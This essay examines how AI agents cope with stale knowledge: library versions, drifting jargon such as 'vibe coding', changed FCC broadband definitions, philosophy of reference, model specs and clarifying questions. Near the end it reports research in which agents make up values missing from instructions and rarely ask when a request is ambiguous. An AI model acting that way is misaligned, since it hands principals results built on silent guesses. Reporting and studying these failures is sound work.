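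*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write code for the pinned version. Its benchmark, VersionExec, has 316 tasks that use 13 Python libraries. The researchers ran the models' code for each task in two environments, one with older releases and one with newer ones. The table shows the share of first attempts that passed the tests.

| Model | Older, version not named | Older, version named | Newer, version not named | Newer, version named |
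|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.7% | 26.5% | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.7% | 28.6% | 36.8% | 36.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 41.4% | 44.3% |

Without a named version, all three models scored about 10 points lower in the older environment. Naming the library and its version recovered only 2 to 4 of those points. So an agent can identify the right version, as the first step of the procedure requires, and still write code for another one.

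The researchers wanted tasks on which the version mattered, so they removed every task that GPT-5.4 solved in both environments. This selection makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary work, and the low scores don't measure how well these models do on Python tasks in general.

Official documentation for the right version raised the scores of two of the three models in the older environment by about 4 points, and that of GPT-OSS-20B by less than 1. Le-Anh and colleagues raised the scores there more, to between 29.4 and 37.7 per cent, with a system that searches the source code of the installed libraries. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had to draw a chart with a 2018 release of the Seaborn library. Even with documentation, it called `histplot`, which that release doesn't contain. With the installed source code in its prompt, it used the older `distplot`, and the code ran.

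### The versions models pick for themselves

When nobody names a version, a model that writes a complete program may have to choose one. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, involving 267 Python libraries. Under one prompt, the model had to write a version number beside each library it imported. Under the other, it had to list the libraries and their versions in a separate file, whose format allows the version to be left out.

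Whether a model pinned library versions depended largely on the format. For the same questions, GPT-5.4 gave a version from memory for 95 per cent of libraries when it had to write one beside each import, but for only 6 per cent in the separate list, where it usually left the choice to the installer.

When models chose a version, they kept to a few popular releases. Three-quarters of the versions they gave for Requests were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43 per cent were 1.24.3. Depending on the model, the median release date of the chosen versions was 9 to 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff.

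Both ends of that range are doubtful because they belong to Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, and the researchers obtained those models' cutoffs by asking the models, which is unreliable. Wang and colleagues also found that models named releases from after their supposed cutoffs, and concluded that the models had extrapolated the next version number. For some of these models, a wrong cutoff date is a simpler explanation. GPT-5.4 is a safer example because OpenAI published its cutoff, August 2025. Its median choice was about 16 months older than that.

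So models tend to choose law that is too new and libraries that are too old. The software results suggest that models favour releases from a familiar period more than old releases in general. Kimi-K2.5's median choice dates from July 2023. In VersionExec, the same model did better in the newer environment, where most libraries date from 2021 to 2024, than in the older one. The newer environment includes Requests 2.31.0, the version the models chose most often. A model that works best with releases from around 2023 will tend to choose versions that are too new for a project from 2019 and too old for one that starts today.

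An old release can be the right choice if it suits the environment. With Python 3.10, 91 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check with the versions it had chosen. With Python 3.12, from 2023, only 34 per cent did, mainly because many older releases need a component that Python's developers had removed. The model had picked versions that suited an earlier environment, without taking account of the one it was given.

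Old releases can also have known security flaws, because staying on a fixed version keeps out repairs as well as unwanted changes. When models wrote versions beside their imports, 37 to 56 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, had at least one vulnerable library. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so the rate for all Python code would be lower. Still, most of the flaws were public before the models' stated cutoffs.

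The researchers then tried two remedies. Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws had almost no effect, with the share of affected tasks going from 46 to 44 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 51 to 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Supplying a suitable version for each library cut the share to 11 and 15 per cent. On a second set of tasks, supplying versions also raised the share of Claude's code that installed and passed the automatic check from 16 to 90 per cent, and its pass rate on tests of what the code did from 7 to 46 per cent. GPT-5.4 had already chosen versions that mostly installed, so its pass rate on the check rose less, from 77 to 91 per cent, and its test results did not improve.

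A general reminder worked for Chinese law but failed for library versions, probably because the legal questions included more of the information needed to answer them. The facts of a legal case usually include the dates, and the models knew when the Code took effect, so a model that remembered to check could work out the answer. A programming question doesn't include which releases of a library have security flaws, so the model would have to recall that for each version number, which a reminder to be careful can't help it do if it doesn't have the information.

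## New and shifting jargon with no official definition

An agent can look up the broadband benchmark because the FCC publishes and dates it. But much technical jargon has no issuing body. Someone starts using a word, others copy it, and its meaning shifts as it spreads. An agent can't choose between the meanings by edition or effective date, because the word has neither.

### "Vibe coding" from February to November 2025

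Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the phrase "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described telling a model what he wanted, accepting all its changes without reading them, and more or less forgetting about the code. On 19 March the programmer Simon Willison objected that people were already using the phrase for any programming with AI. He argued that it didn't apply if somebody had reviewed, tested and understood what the model wrote. On 6 November the dictionary publisher Collins named "vibe coding" its word of the year. Collins defined it as the use of AI prompted in ordinary language to help write code, and did not mention whether anyone reads the result.

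Suppose that in October 2026 a software company asks its agent to list the vibe-coded changes to its payment system so an engineer can check them. Here are four invented changes.

| Change | Who wrote it | Who reviewed it | Vibe-coded in Karpathy's sense? | In Collins's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a model | nobody | yes | yes |
| B | a model | an engineer, who read and tested every line | no | yes |
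| C | an engineer, with a model's help | a second engineer | no | yes |
| D | an engineer, without AI | a second engineer | no | no |
| **Total** | | | **1** | **3** |

If the company uses the wider sense and the agent uses the narrower one, nobody will check changes B and C. In the opposite case, an engineer will spend time on code that colleagues have already reviewed.

A model whose training data ended in March 2025 would have learned mostly the narrower sense, if it had learned the phrase at all. But that sense isn't outdated the way 25/3 is, because nobody has replaced it. Collins records how people use words and has no authority over programmers, who can still use the phrase as Karpathy did.

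The change has no clear date either. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026), a critique of a standard test for detecting changes in word meaning, argues that if meaning changes continuously, comparing "before" and "after" imposes artificial categories. Both senses of "vibe coding" were in use by March 2025, so the agent could not determine which changes to list even from a precise as-of date.

### What fixes a meaning when nobody sets it

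In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that people routinely use words they cannot fully define. Someone who buys a gold ring may not know how to tell gold from a good imitation, but their word "gold" still refers to gold. Some people, such as jewellers and chemists, know how to apply the word correctly, and everyone else relies on them. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*.

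Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell another of his examples. A person who doesn't know any difference between elms and beeches points at an elm and says, "This is a beech." The statement is false because of how other people, including tree experts, use the word "beech".

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge made a similar argument about words that a speaker partly misunderstands. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers his kind of thigh pain. His statement would be true there. Since the man is the same in both cases, the difference in meaning must come from the community.

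The county's agent resembles Burge's patient when it counts three homes as having broadband. It has many correct beliefs about broadband and one wrong belief about what the word covers, and the FCC can correct it as the doctor corrected the patient. No one has the authority to correct how people use "vibe coding." Karpathy coined the phrase, but programmers were soon using it differently.

Burge's example suggests a useful test, which is to ask whose correction the speaker would accept. An engineer at the payment company would probably accept the head of engineering's view of what counts as vibe-coded there, but probably wouldn't change a review policy because of a dictionary's definition.

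### Moving to a community that uses the word differently

Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water", and their word refers to XYZ. Philosophers later asked what happens when a person from Earth, usually named Oscar, moves there without noticing. In these *slow switching* cases, Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O when he arrives, but after he has lived long enough among people who use it for XYZ, it comes to refer to XYZ.

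To "table" a motion means to set it aside in an American meeting, but to put it forward for discussion in a British one. An American clerk who moves to London may use the word in the American sense in her first week and in the British sense ten years later.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes two accounts of such a move. On the "conceptual replacement" account, the speaker loses the old meaning and gains the new one. On the "conceptual addition" account, the speaker has both. The clerk's "tabled" can then have its American meaning in a story about her old job and its British meaning in today's minutes.

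It is hard to decide when a switch is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jane Heal notes that if Oscar were asked in his first few days on the new planet what he means by "water", he would point to a mixture of things from both planets. She considers the switch complete when examples he remembers from the new planet have become his standard for what counts as water.

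Sanford Goldberg proposes interpreting speakers by their present surroundings unless there is a reason not to. One reason is that the speaker has only just arrived. Another may be that the speaker intends to describe a remembered event from the old place, especially if the speaker would reject the new interpretation on learning of the move. This second exception works much like an as-of date, because the event determines which meaning applies.

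### Whether a model's words follow its training text or its users

Deploying a model is a little like moving Oscar, because the model learns words from people writing in one period and then uses them with people in a later one. Philosophers who write about language models have mostly asked whether a model's words refer to anything, but their arguments also bear on which community's meaning the words have.

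The case for the training text starts from the idea that what a word refers to depends on its history. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, who did prove it. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use traces back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence also got the name from those people, so its use may refer to Peano as well. On this view, a model that learned "vibe coding" from text written in February 2025 uses the term as programmers did that month.

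Heal's condition gives some support to this answer. A model's weights normally stay fixed after deployment, so unless the system stores notes, the model can't build up remembered examples from its new surroundings across conversations, and each conversation resembles Oscar's first day on Twin Earth.

The case for present users starts from the fact that models interact with them, not with the people who wrote the training data. Mandelkern and Linzen count such ordinary speech and interaction as evidence that models belong to our linguistic community. Goldberg's default would also favour present users, although his exception for new arrivals might apply at the start of every conversation.

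Designers' intentions are another possible source of meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* looks to the designers to explain how a model's names refer, and rejects the idea that they refer through a chain leading back to the people who wrote its training data. A company that sells an assistant in 2026 presumably intends its customers to understand its words in their current senses. If so, this view also favours the meanings that present users give those words.

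Some philosophers doubt that either community is enough. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites Saul Kripke's requirement that, to borrow a word's reference, a speaker must intend to use the word as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes a similar requirement to Putnam and calls it controversial whether models can have such intentions. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history does not, in general, explain what it refers to. Ostertag also distinguishes their view from those that require intentions or beliefs. Philosophers remain far from agreement, and Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts 16 logically possible positions, five of which have defenders.

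Mandelkern and Linzen also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make it indeterminate what its words refer to. Such indeterminacy seems the most plausible description of a word with two current senses. A model may be trained on text from programmers who use "vibe coding" narrowly and from those who use it widely, and neither group is obviously the model's own community.

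An agent can do its work without settling any of this, because the words in an instruction mean what the principal uses them to mean. "Vibe-coded" in the company's request has the company's meaning, even if the model would use the term differently. The dispute matters more for the agent's reply. If the agent writes "three changes are vibe-coded", readers will interpret the phrase in their own sense, whichever side of the dispute is right. The agent can avoid this problem by writing "three changes contain code written by a model".

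### How a court establishes what a trade means

Courts often have to decide what people in a trade mean by a word that no statute defines. The main U.S. rule is section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that the states have adopted with some variations. It defines a *usage of trade* as a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly that the parties can justifiably expect it in their own transaction. Such a practice can include using a word in a special sense.

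A party that relies on a usage of trade has to show several things:

- The usage exists, and it covers the matter in dispute. These are questions of fact, which the party can support with testimony from people in the trade. If a written trade code contains the usage, the court interprets the code as a matter of law.
- People in the trade follow the usage regularly. The official comments on the Code say that it need not be ancient or universal, so a new usage can qualify even if a few dealers reject it.
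- Both parties work in the trade, or they know of the usage or should know of it.
- The other party had enough notice of this evidence to avoid unfair surprise.

A usage of trade is also the weakest of four guides to a contract's meaning. The other three, from strongest to weakest, are the contract's express terms, how the parties have carried out this contract, and how they dealt with each other in earlier ones. A court tries to read all four together and uses the ranking only if they conflict. An agent could reasonably use the same order, starting with any definition in the instruction, then how the principal has used the word in this task, then how the principal used it in earlier tasks, and finally how other people in the field use it.

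*Frigaliment v. B.N.S.*, a well-known New York case from 1960, before the Code applied there, shows how hard it can be to prove a usage. A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken from an American seller, expecting young birds for broiling and frying, but received older birds suitable only for stewing. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird in the trade, but it lost the case. Because the seller was new to poultry, the buyer had to prove that the seller knew of this usage or that it was too widely known to miss. One of the buyer's own witnesses wrote "broiler" in his contracts when he wanted young birds, which suggested that "chicken" alone wasn't specific enough.

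"Vibe coding" would probably fail this test among programmers in general. Willison's objection is evidence that many people used the phrase broadly, but also that some experienced programmers did not accept that use. A single company could still use the phrase consistently in its own way, and its agent would find the evidence in the company's messages, policies and review notes. Counting web pages would be less useful, because it could show which sense is more common but not which one the company uses.

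### Learning a word from one example

An agent that finds such evidence still has to work out the meaning from it. *KoAGE* measures how well models do this in Korean. It collected 4,271 new words and phrases, dated each by its earliest known use, and tested 21 models. In one task, a model had to define a word without any context. In another, it also saw one sentence that used the word. A second model compared each definition with a reference definition.

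Given only the word, the 13 proprietary models correctly defined 34.7 per cent of words that appeared before their training cutoffs and 11.1 per cent of those that appeared later. With one example of the word in use, the figures were 51.7 and 31.2 per cent. The two tasks covered somewhat different sets of words, so the difference between 11 and 31 per cent is only a rough measure of how much the example helped. A separate test used the same later words throughout and also gave the models web search. The table shows how many definitions were correct.

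| Model | Words tested | Word alone | With one example | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Two of the models learned a good deal from a single sentence, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite learned almost nothing. Web search helped all three more, but these words are public, and people may already have explained them online. A company's private jargon usually isn't explained there, so the agent would depend on examples.

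When given one example, each model got about another quarter of its definitions partly right, meaning related to the reference but different in scope, focus or what they referred to. Defining "vibe coding" as "programming with AI" would be partly right for a company that uses the narrower sense, and it would add two extra changes to the list. The boundary between right and partly right is also uncertain, since the grading model agreed with a human grader on only 72 per cent of definitions written from an example.

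Models were much better at choosing where a word fits. When filling a blank from four options, the proprietary models were right 83 per cent of the time on words from after their cutoffs, and 86 per cent of the time even on words they had failed to define. An agent may therefore use a principal's term naturally without knowing exactly what it covers, and the principal could easily mistake this for understanding.

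A model can still fail to define a new word when its training data includes the year the word first appeared. *KoAGE* reports that five models correctly defined only 13 to 30 per cent of the words that first appeared in the year of their cutoff. *KoAGE* calls this narrow range a striking regularity, but it depends on the choice of models. Across all 12 models with a documented cutoff, the share runs from 0.5 to 30 per cent.

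Five recent models were more accurate on words that appeared more often in the researchers' own collection of Korean text. Among words with the same number of mentions, the models were more accurate on older ones, by about 3.5 percentage points per year. This fits the idea that models learn best what appears most often in their training data, although the researchers could not count mentions in the training data itself.

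A word's form also gives clues to its meaning. Proprietary models defined 19.5 per cent of later words whose parts made the meaning clear, but only 1.9 per cent of those whose parts revealed little. For example, a phrase that translates literally as "rested youth", for young people who are neither working nor looking for work, is easier to guess than an abbreviation that keeps one syllable from each of three words.

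### Choosing examples that separate two senses

A sentence often fits several meanings of a term, so the choice of example matters. Suppose the payment company's agent thinks the company is 80 per cent likely to use the wider sense of "vibe coding" and 20 per cent likely to use the narrower one. It then finds the message "We vibe-coded the dashboard over the weekend." People could write this just as easily with either sense in mind, so the probabilities should not change.

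A second message is more helpful: "Ana read every line, so it isn't vibe-coded." If this is ten times as likely from people who use the narrower sense, the probability of that sense becomes

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.71,

or about 71 per cent. One message that rules something out has changed the agent's best guess, while any number of messages like the first would leave it unchanged. A principal who wants an agent to learn a term from examples should therefore include at least one case that looks as if it belongs but doesn't.

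### Old words with new senses

*KoAGE* covers only new word forms. It excludes existing words that gained a new sense, because the first appearance of a form can be observed, but it is hard to date when a new sense becomes established. So the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model learns that a familiar word now means something else, which was the harder case in the tests with invented vocabularies.

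An older benchmark, NEO-BENCH, does include some existing words that have gained a new sense. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English terms that emerged around 2020 to 2023, and 217 were of this kind. One is "ice", which drivers of electric cars use for petrol and diesel cars that block charging spaces.

Zheng and colleagues found that models predicted sentences containing existing words with new meanings more easily than sentences containing other new terms. But the models defined and translated these words correctly least often, and often used the most common meaning instead. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, and 217 terms is a small sample.

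A related experiment suggests why the surrounding sentence may not correct a model's understanding of a term. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (Periti, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024) replaced words in real sentences, such as "cat" with "chair" in "the cat was purring loudly", and compared the model's internal representations of the two words. If the context had determined the meaning, "chair" would have become more like "cat", but the context had little or no effect when the replacement was an unrelated word. The experiment used BERT models, which are much smaller than today's chat models and of an older type, so the result illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about current agents.

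Newer evidence from Chinese is more encouraging. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 expressions, including 850 existing words with new senses. One is the word for fish farming, which people now also use for keeping several romantic prospects at once. The five strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, correctly defined 55 to 67 per cent of the 850 words. Each did about as well on these words as on the full set, or slightly better, so new senses of familiar words caused no special difficulty.

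The results may differ from NEO-BENCH's because of how much text about the new senses was in the models' training data. About half of the Chinese expressions came from two public wikis, and Zhao and colleagues did not separate words that changed before a model's training cutoff from those that changed after it.

The five models did far better, at 96 to 98 per cent, when they had to pick which of four sentences used a word in its new sense. The other three used the ordinary sense, so a model could succeed by identifying the sentence that differed, without being able to define the new sense. An agent that reads a single instruction cannot make this comparison unless it collects other uses of the word.

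Slang and internet memes make up much of this material, and technical jargon may behave differently. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering technical jargon, since 801 of its 1,785 Korean terms belong to specialist fields such as health. Nine models averaged about 30 to 50 out of 100 on most tasks, even though most of the models came out after many of the terms had appeared. But the benchmark takes its terms from newspapers and excludes expressions specific to one group, so it leaves out jargon that only one company or team uses.

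An agent can collect examples of such jargon before defining it. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) treats these as two steps, first finding sentences that use the word in the new sense and then having a model define the word from them. The payment company's agent could gather dated messages and review notes that mention vibe coding, set aside those that fit both senses, and draft a definition from the rest. If the messages conflict, it can ask the head of engineering whether change B, which a model wrote and an engineer fully reviewed, belongs on the list.

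## When the principal's usage and the official definition differ

In a company's instructions, "vibe-coded" means whatever the company normally uses it to mean, because the phrase has no official definition. "Broadband" is harder to interpret because the county may use it differently from the FCC, and the agent's model may have learned a third meaning. The question "How many homes on Mill Lane have broadband?" doesn't show which meaning the county intends, so the agent needs other evidence.

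The table shows four situations in October 2026. In the third, the county asks how many homes meet the FCC's long-term speed goal.

| Situation | County means | Model has learned | FCC's current figure | Count in the county's sense | Count in the model's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County current, model stale | 100/20 | 25/3 | 100/20 | 1 | 3 |
| Model current, county uses the old sense | 25/3 | 100/20 | 100/20 | 3 | 1 |
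| Both behind a recent change | 1,000/500 | 1,000/500 | none | 0 | 0 |
| County uses a house definition | 100 Mbps download, any upload | 100/20 | 100/20 | 2 | 1 |

### Four disagreements over Mill Lane

When the county uses the FCC's current benchmark but the model learned an older one, the county wants a total of one, and any outside rule that uses the FCC's benchmark requires the same. The agent should look up the benchmark and report "one home, at the FCC's 100/20 benchmark". If it skips the search, it should still write "at 25/3" next to its total of three, because an officer who knows the current benchmark would notice the old speeds at once but could easily accept "three" on its own.

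The reverse case takes more care. An officer who has worked with 25/3 since 2015 writes, "Send our grants leaflet to the house on Mill Lane that doesn't have broadband." She expects one house, and only number 1 lacks 25/3, but numbers 1, 2 and 3 all lack 100/20. If the leaflet is about BEAD funding for "unserved" homes, her old figure is right and only number 1 should get it. If it is about a programme that uses the FCC's current benchmark, all three should get it, and she would want to know. The agent shouldn't quietly replace her definition with its own. Before sending anything, it can tell her that one house lacks 25/3 and three lack 100/20, and ask which programme the leaflet is for.

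A mistake is harder to catch when the model and the officer share it. According to a news report, *FCC abolishes gigabit speed goal, suggesting it is unfair to slower technologies*, the FCC dropped its long-term goal of 1,000/500 Mbps on 14 August 2026. A model whose training data ends in June 2026 will have learned the goal, and a busy officer may have missed the news. Both would then accept that no home on Mill Lane meets "the FCC's goal". Asking the officer would only confirm the error, but a search would correct it. The agent should report that no home reaches 1,000/500 and that the FCC no longer has such a goal. The county can keep the figure as its own target, as long as it doesn't attribute it to the FCC.

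Finally, the county may have its own definition. Its residents complain mostly about slow downloads, so its broadband plan counts any home that can get 100 Mbps for downloads, whatever the upload speed. Two homes is then the correct count, although it would be an error if the agent were applying the FCC's definition and forgot the upload speed. The agent should use the county's definition without arguing about it each time, and print it wherever the total appears, because a reporter who quotes the table will otherwise assume the FCC's.

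The FCC (2026) does this itself at the start of a report on internet access at the end of 2024, where it defines the term "for purposes of this report" as service of at least 200 kilobits per second (0.2 Mbps). Readers are unlikely to confuse that with the 100/20 benchmark.

### Whose meaning should count

One position is that the agent should follow the speaker's intended meaning, because the county gives the instruction and will use the result, and the agent can usually ask what it meant. This works well for the in-house definition. It works poorly when the speaker is mistaken about a rule someone else made. Suppose the officer asks the agent to complete a state grant form listing the homes that lack broadband, and the form defines broadband as 100/20. If the agent follows her 25/3 meaning, it will list one home, and the households at numbers 2 and 3 will miss a grant they qualify for.

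A defender of this position could reply that the officer intended to list the homes that qualify, and that 25/3 was only a mistaken belief about which ones do. That is probably true, but the agent then has to decide which of her intentions to follow. As in Burge's arthritis example, it can consider whether she would accept a correction from the state office. If she would, the agent should use 100/20 and tell her. If she insists on 25/3 after the agent explains the problem, the agent shouldn't submit the form as if it met the state's definition.

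Others would have the agent follow the authoritative definition, because it is public, it is the same for everyone, and the agent can look it up without guessing what the principal meant. A principal who doesn't define a term often expects the official sense. But one authority may define the same word in several ways. Internet providers have to tell the FCC how many broadband connections they have in each area, and the FCC's instructions, *How to Format Fixed Broadband Subscription Data*, cover every connection faster than 200 kilobits per second in at least one direction. The FCC was using that threshold for its data collection in 2004.

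The instructions include a worked example of a cable company with customers in three areas. The table adds up its connections under three definitions.

| Definition | Connections in the FCC's example |
|---|---|
| Over 0.2 Mbps in at least one direction (required for this filing) | 627 |
| At least 25/3 | 25 |
| At least 100/20 | 5 |

An agent that updated the filing to the FCC's current 100/20 benchmark would wrongly report 5 connections instead of 627. That benchmark is official and comes from the same agency, but it does not apply to this form.

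The remaining position is to follow the definition that will govern how the principal uses the output. This gives the right answer for both the state form and the FCC filing. It also makes the agent read the rule closely, which can turn up criteria besides the speed threshold. Under the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, the law behind BEAD, a home with 25/3 service can still be "unserved" if the service is unreliable or has too much delay for real-time applications.

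The same law classifies whole projects. In an "unserved service project", at least 80 per cent of the locations must be unserved. In an "underserved service project", at least 80 per cent must be either unserved or underserved. If all the connections on Mill Lane are reliable and have little delay, only one of the four homes is unserved and three, or 75 per cent, are unserved or underserved. A project covering the whole road would therefore meet neither definition. A project that left out number 4 would be an underserved service project, because all three remaining homes are unserved or underserved. An agent that only counted homes without broadband, at either benchmark, would not discover that leaving out one home changes the project's classification.

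In the same section that fixes the speeds, Congress defined "broadband" by reference to an FCC regulation "or any successor regulation", so that definition can change. It defined "location" by reference to the FCC's rules as they stood on 15 November 2021, so later changes don't count.

Choosing a definition by what the output is for fails when the principal is questioning the definition itself. Suppose the county had responded to the FCC's 2025 request for comments on its benchmark by arguing that broadband ought to mean 1,000/500, and had asked its agent to count the homes on Mill Lane that would qualify. Because the letter was for an FCC proceeding, the agent would have used the FCC's own benchmark and counted one home, but the county's argument needed the count at 1,000/500, which was zero. The approach also doesn't settle which definition to use when the agent doesn't know what the output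 is for, or when one table will go into both a council newsletter and a grant application.

Each position works when the information it relies on is available, so an agent can combine them. The agent should first establish what the principal will use the output for. If a form, contract or law governs that use, its definition applies. Otherwise, the agent should use the term as the principal does, or follow the official definition if it has no evidence of the principal's usage. The rules about editions and dates then determine which version of the definition to use. If the output has two uses that call for different definitions, it may need two totals.

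### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds an application, then those of the user. Text that a tool returns normally has no authority, although the October 2025 update allows some exceptions when they fit what the user wants. An FCC page that the agent retrieves is therefore evidence about what a word means, but it doesn't oblige the agent to use the FCC's definition. If the county's IT department had put a definition in the application's instructions, that definition would normally take priority over an officer's different usage.

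OpenAI also wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a related rule from an earlier version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." OpenAI made this a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which context can override. An application that asks for only a number might therefore get one without the definition used.

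OpenAI also tells its models that they should typically ignore an instruction they suspect is mistaken, which could cause trouble with outdated terms. An officer who writes "25/3" in October 2026 may look mistaken to a model that has the current benchmark, when she is actually working on a BEAD application or an older table. OpenAI's models are also told to respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it, which should make them less likely to change her figure. It would be safer still to keep the figure and mention the newer one.

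OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A question about the FCC's long-term goal has such a premise, because that goal no longer exists. A September 2025 update added principles for agents, including that they should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. This suggests that the model should prepare the state grant form and leave the officer to submit it. None of these provisions specifically covers a term whose definition has changed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

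Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and others. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants its models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", though it keeps fixed rules for some high-stakes behaviour. Under that approach, the model largely uses its own judgment to decide what to do about an outdated term. Judgment suits this problem because the same sentence can call for four different responses. But a model can only use judgment if it notices that there is something to decide, and an outdated reading gives little sign of that.

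### When to act, look up or ask

"As appropriate" leaves open when a check is worth its cost. A simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance that the sense the agent would use is wrong for the task, and *L* the cost if a wrong result goes out. Let *c* be the cost of a check, and *r* the share of wrong senses that the check would miss. Then

expected cost of acting at once = *pL*,

expected cost of checking first = *c* + *prL*.

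These numbers are all invented. *p* is 30 per cent, close to the earlier estimate for the FCC's benchmark. A search costs 50 cents and misses 40 per cent of wrong senses, because it can find the FCC's benchmark but not a definition that only the county uses. Asking the officer costs $10 in time and delay and misses 10 per cent, because she may not know about a change herself. If the two checks fail independently, doing both misses 4 per cent.

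An error in a draft costs $20 because someone will notice it and redo the count, while one in a regulatory filing costs $20,000 in penalties and repeated work.

| Choice | Cost of checking | Wrong senses missed | Expected cost, draft | Expected cost, filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $0 | 100% | $6.00 | $6,000.00 |
| Look up | $0.50 | 40% | **$2.90** | $2,400.50 |
| Ask | $10.00 | 10% | $10.60 | $610.00 |
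| Look up and ask | $10.50 | 4% | $10.74 | **$250.50** |

The agent should search for both the draft and the filing, but interrupt the officer only for the filing. After searching, it is worth asking the officer if an error would cost more than about $93. Acting without searching or asking makes sense only when the term is very unlikely to be wrong or a mistake would cost almost nothing.

Stating the definition next to the result takes little effort and lowers *L* for a draft, because the officer can see what to correct. It helps much less once the agent has submitted a filing. Even after both checks, the remaining errors account for $240 of the filing's expected cost, so it would be worth paying someone to approve the document before the agent submits it.

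The calculation can go wrong if the agent takes *p* from the model's own confidence. Suppose the model is 98 per cent sure that broadband means 25/3, so the agent sets *p* at 2 per cent. For the draft, acting at once then appears to cost 40 cents and searching 66 cents, so the agent skips the search. If the real chance of error is still 30 per cent, acting at once has an expected cost of $6.00. For the filing, the agent would still both search and ask, because the stakes are so high. The damage is greatest for tasks with stakes between these two. With *p* at 2 per cent, the agent would ask a question after its search only if an error would cost at least $1,389, instead of $93.

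The tests with invented vocabularies showed that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has the right sense of a familiar word. Even a well-calibrated model could be certain, and correct, that the FCC's benchmark is 100/20 without knowing whether the officer means 100/20. The earlier check for changed terms and how often the county has corrected the agent are better evidence for *p*.

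### Whether models ask

Recent experiments suggest that models ask clarifying questions less often than such a calculation would justify. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) had models judge whether questions were ambiguous, and in what way, and also gave them the same questions as ordinary requests. The models often recognised the ambiguity when asked about it but rarely asked for clarification when they received the question as an ordinary request.

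Retrieved text made models even less likely to ask or to indicate that they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a problem for the county because an agent needs retrieval to correct a stale definition. An agent that finds the FCC's latest report may apply the 100/20 benchmark without asking whether the count is for a BEAD application. The operator could reduce this risk by telling the agent to find out what the count is for before it searches.

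When an instruction leaves out something a tool needs, agents also tend to make it up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites this finding from an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench. It also cites ClarifyMT-Bench, a test in which all ten models asked too few questions and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. The county's agent does something similar when it enters 25/3 as the minimum speed a database query requires, even though the officer never gave a speed.

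A test that rewarded only asking would favour an agent that questions everything. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs each task in which the agent should hold back with a similar one it should carry out. A pair for Mill Lane might be "How many homes have broadband?" for an unspecified grant form, and "How many homes can get 100/20?" for the same form. A good agent would ask about the first and answer the second.

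Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their alternative, CIGAsk, trains a model on both when to ask and what to ask. It scores a question by how much the user's reply improves a second model's prediction of the right answer:

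gain = log *p*(right answer | request and reply) − log *p*(right answer | request).

Suppose the right answer is one home and the second model initially gives it a probability of 25 per cent. If the agent asks, "Can you tell me more about what you need?" and the officer replies, "Just the number of homes", the probability stays at 25 per cent and the gain is zero. If the agent instead asks which report the count is for and the officer replies, "This year's comparison with the FCC's figures", the probability might rise to 75 per cent. The gain is then ln 3, or about 1.1.

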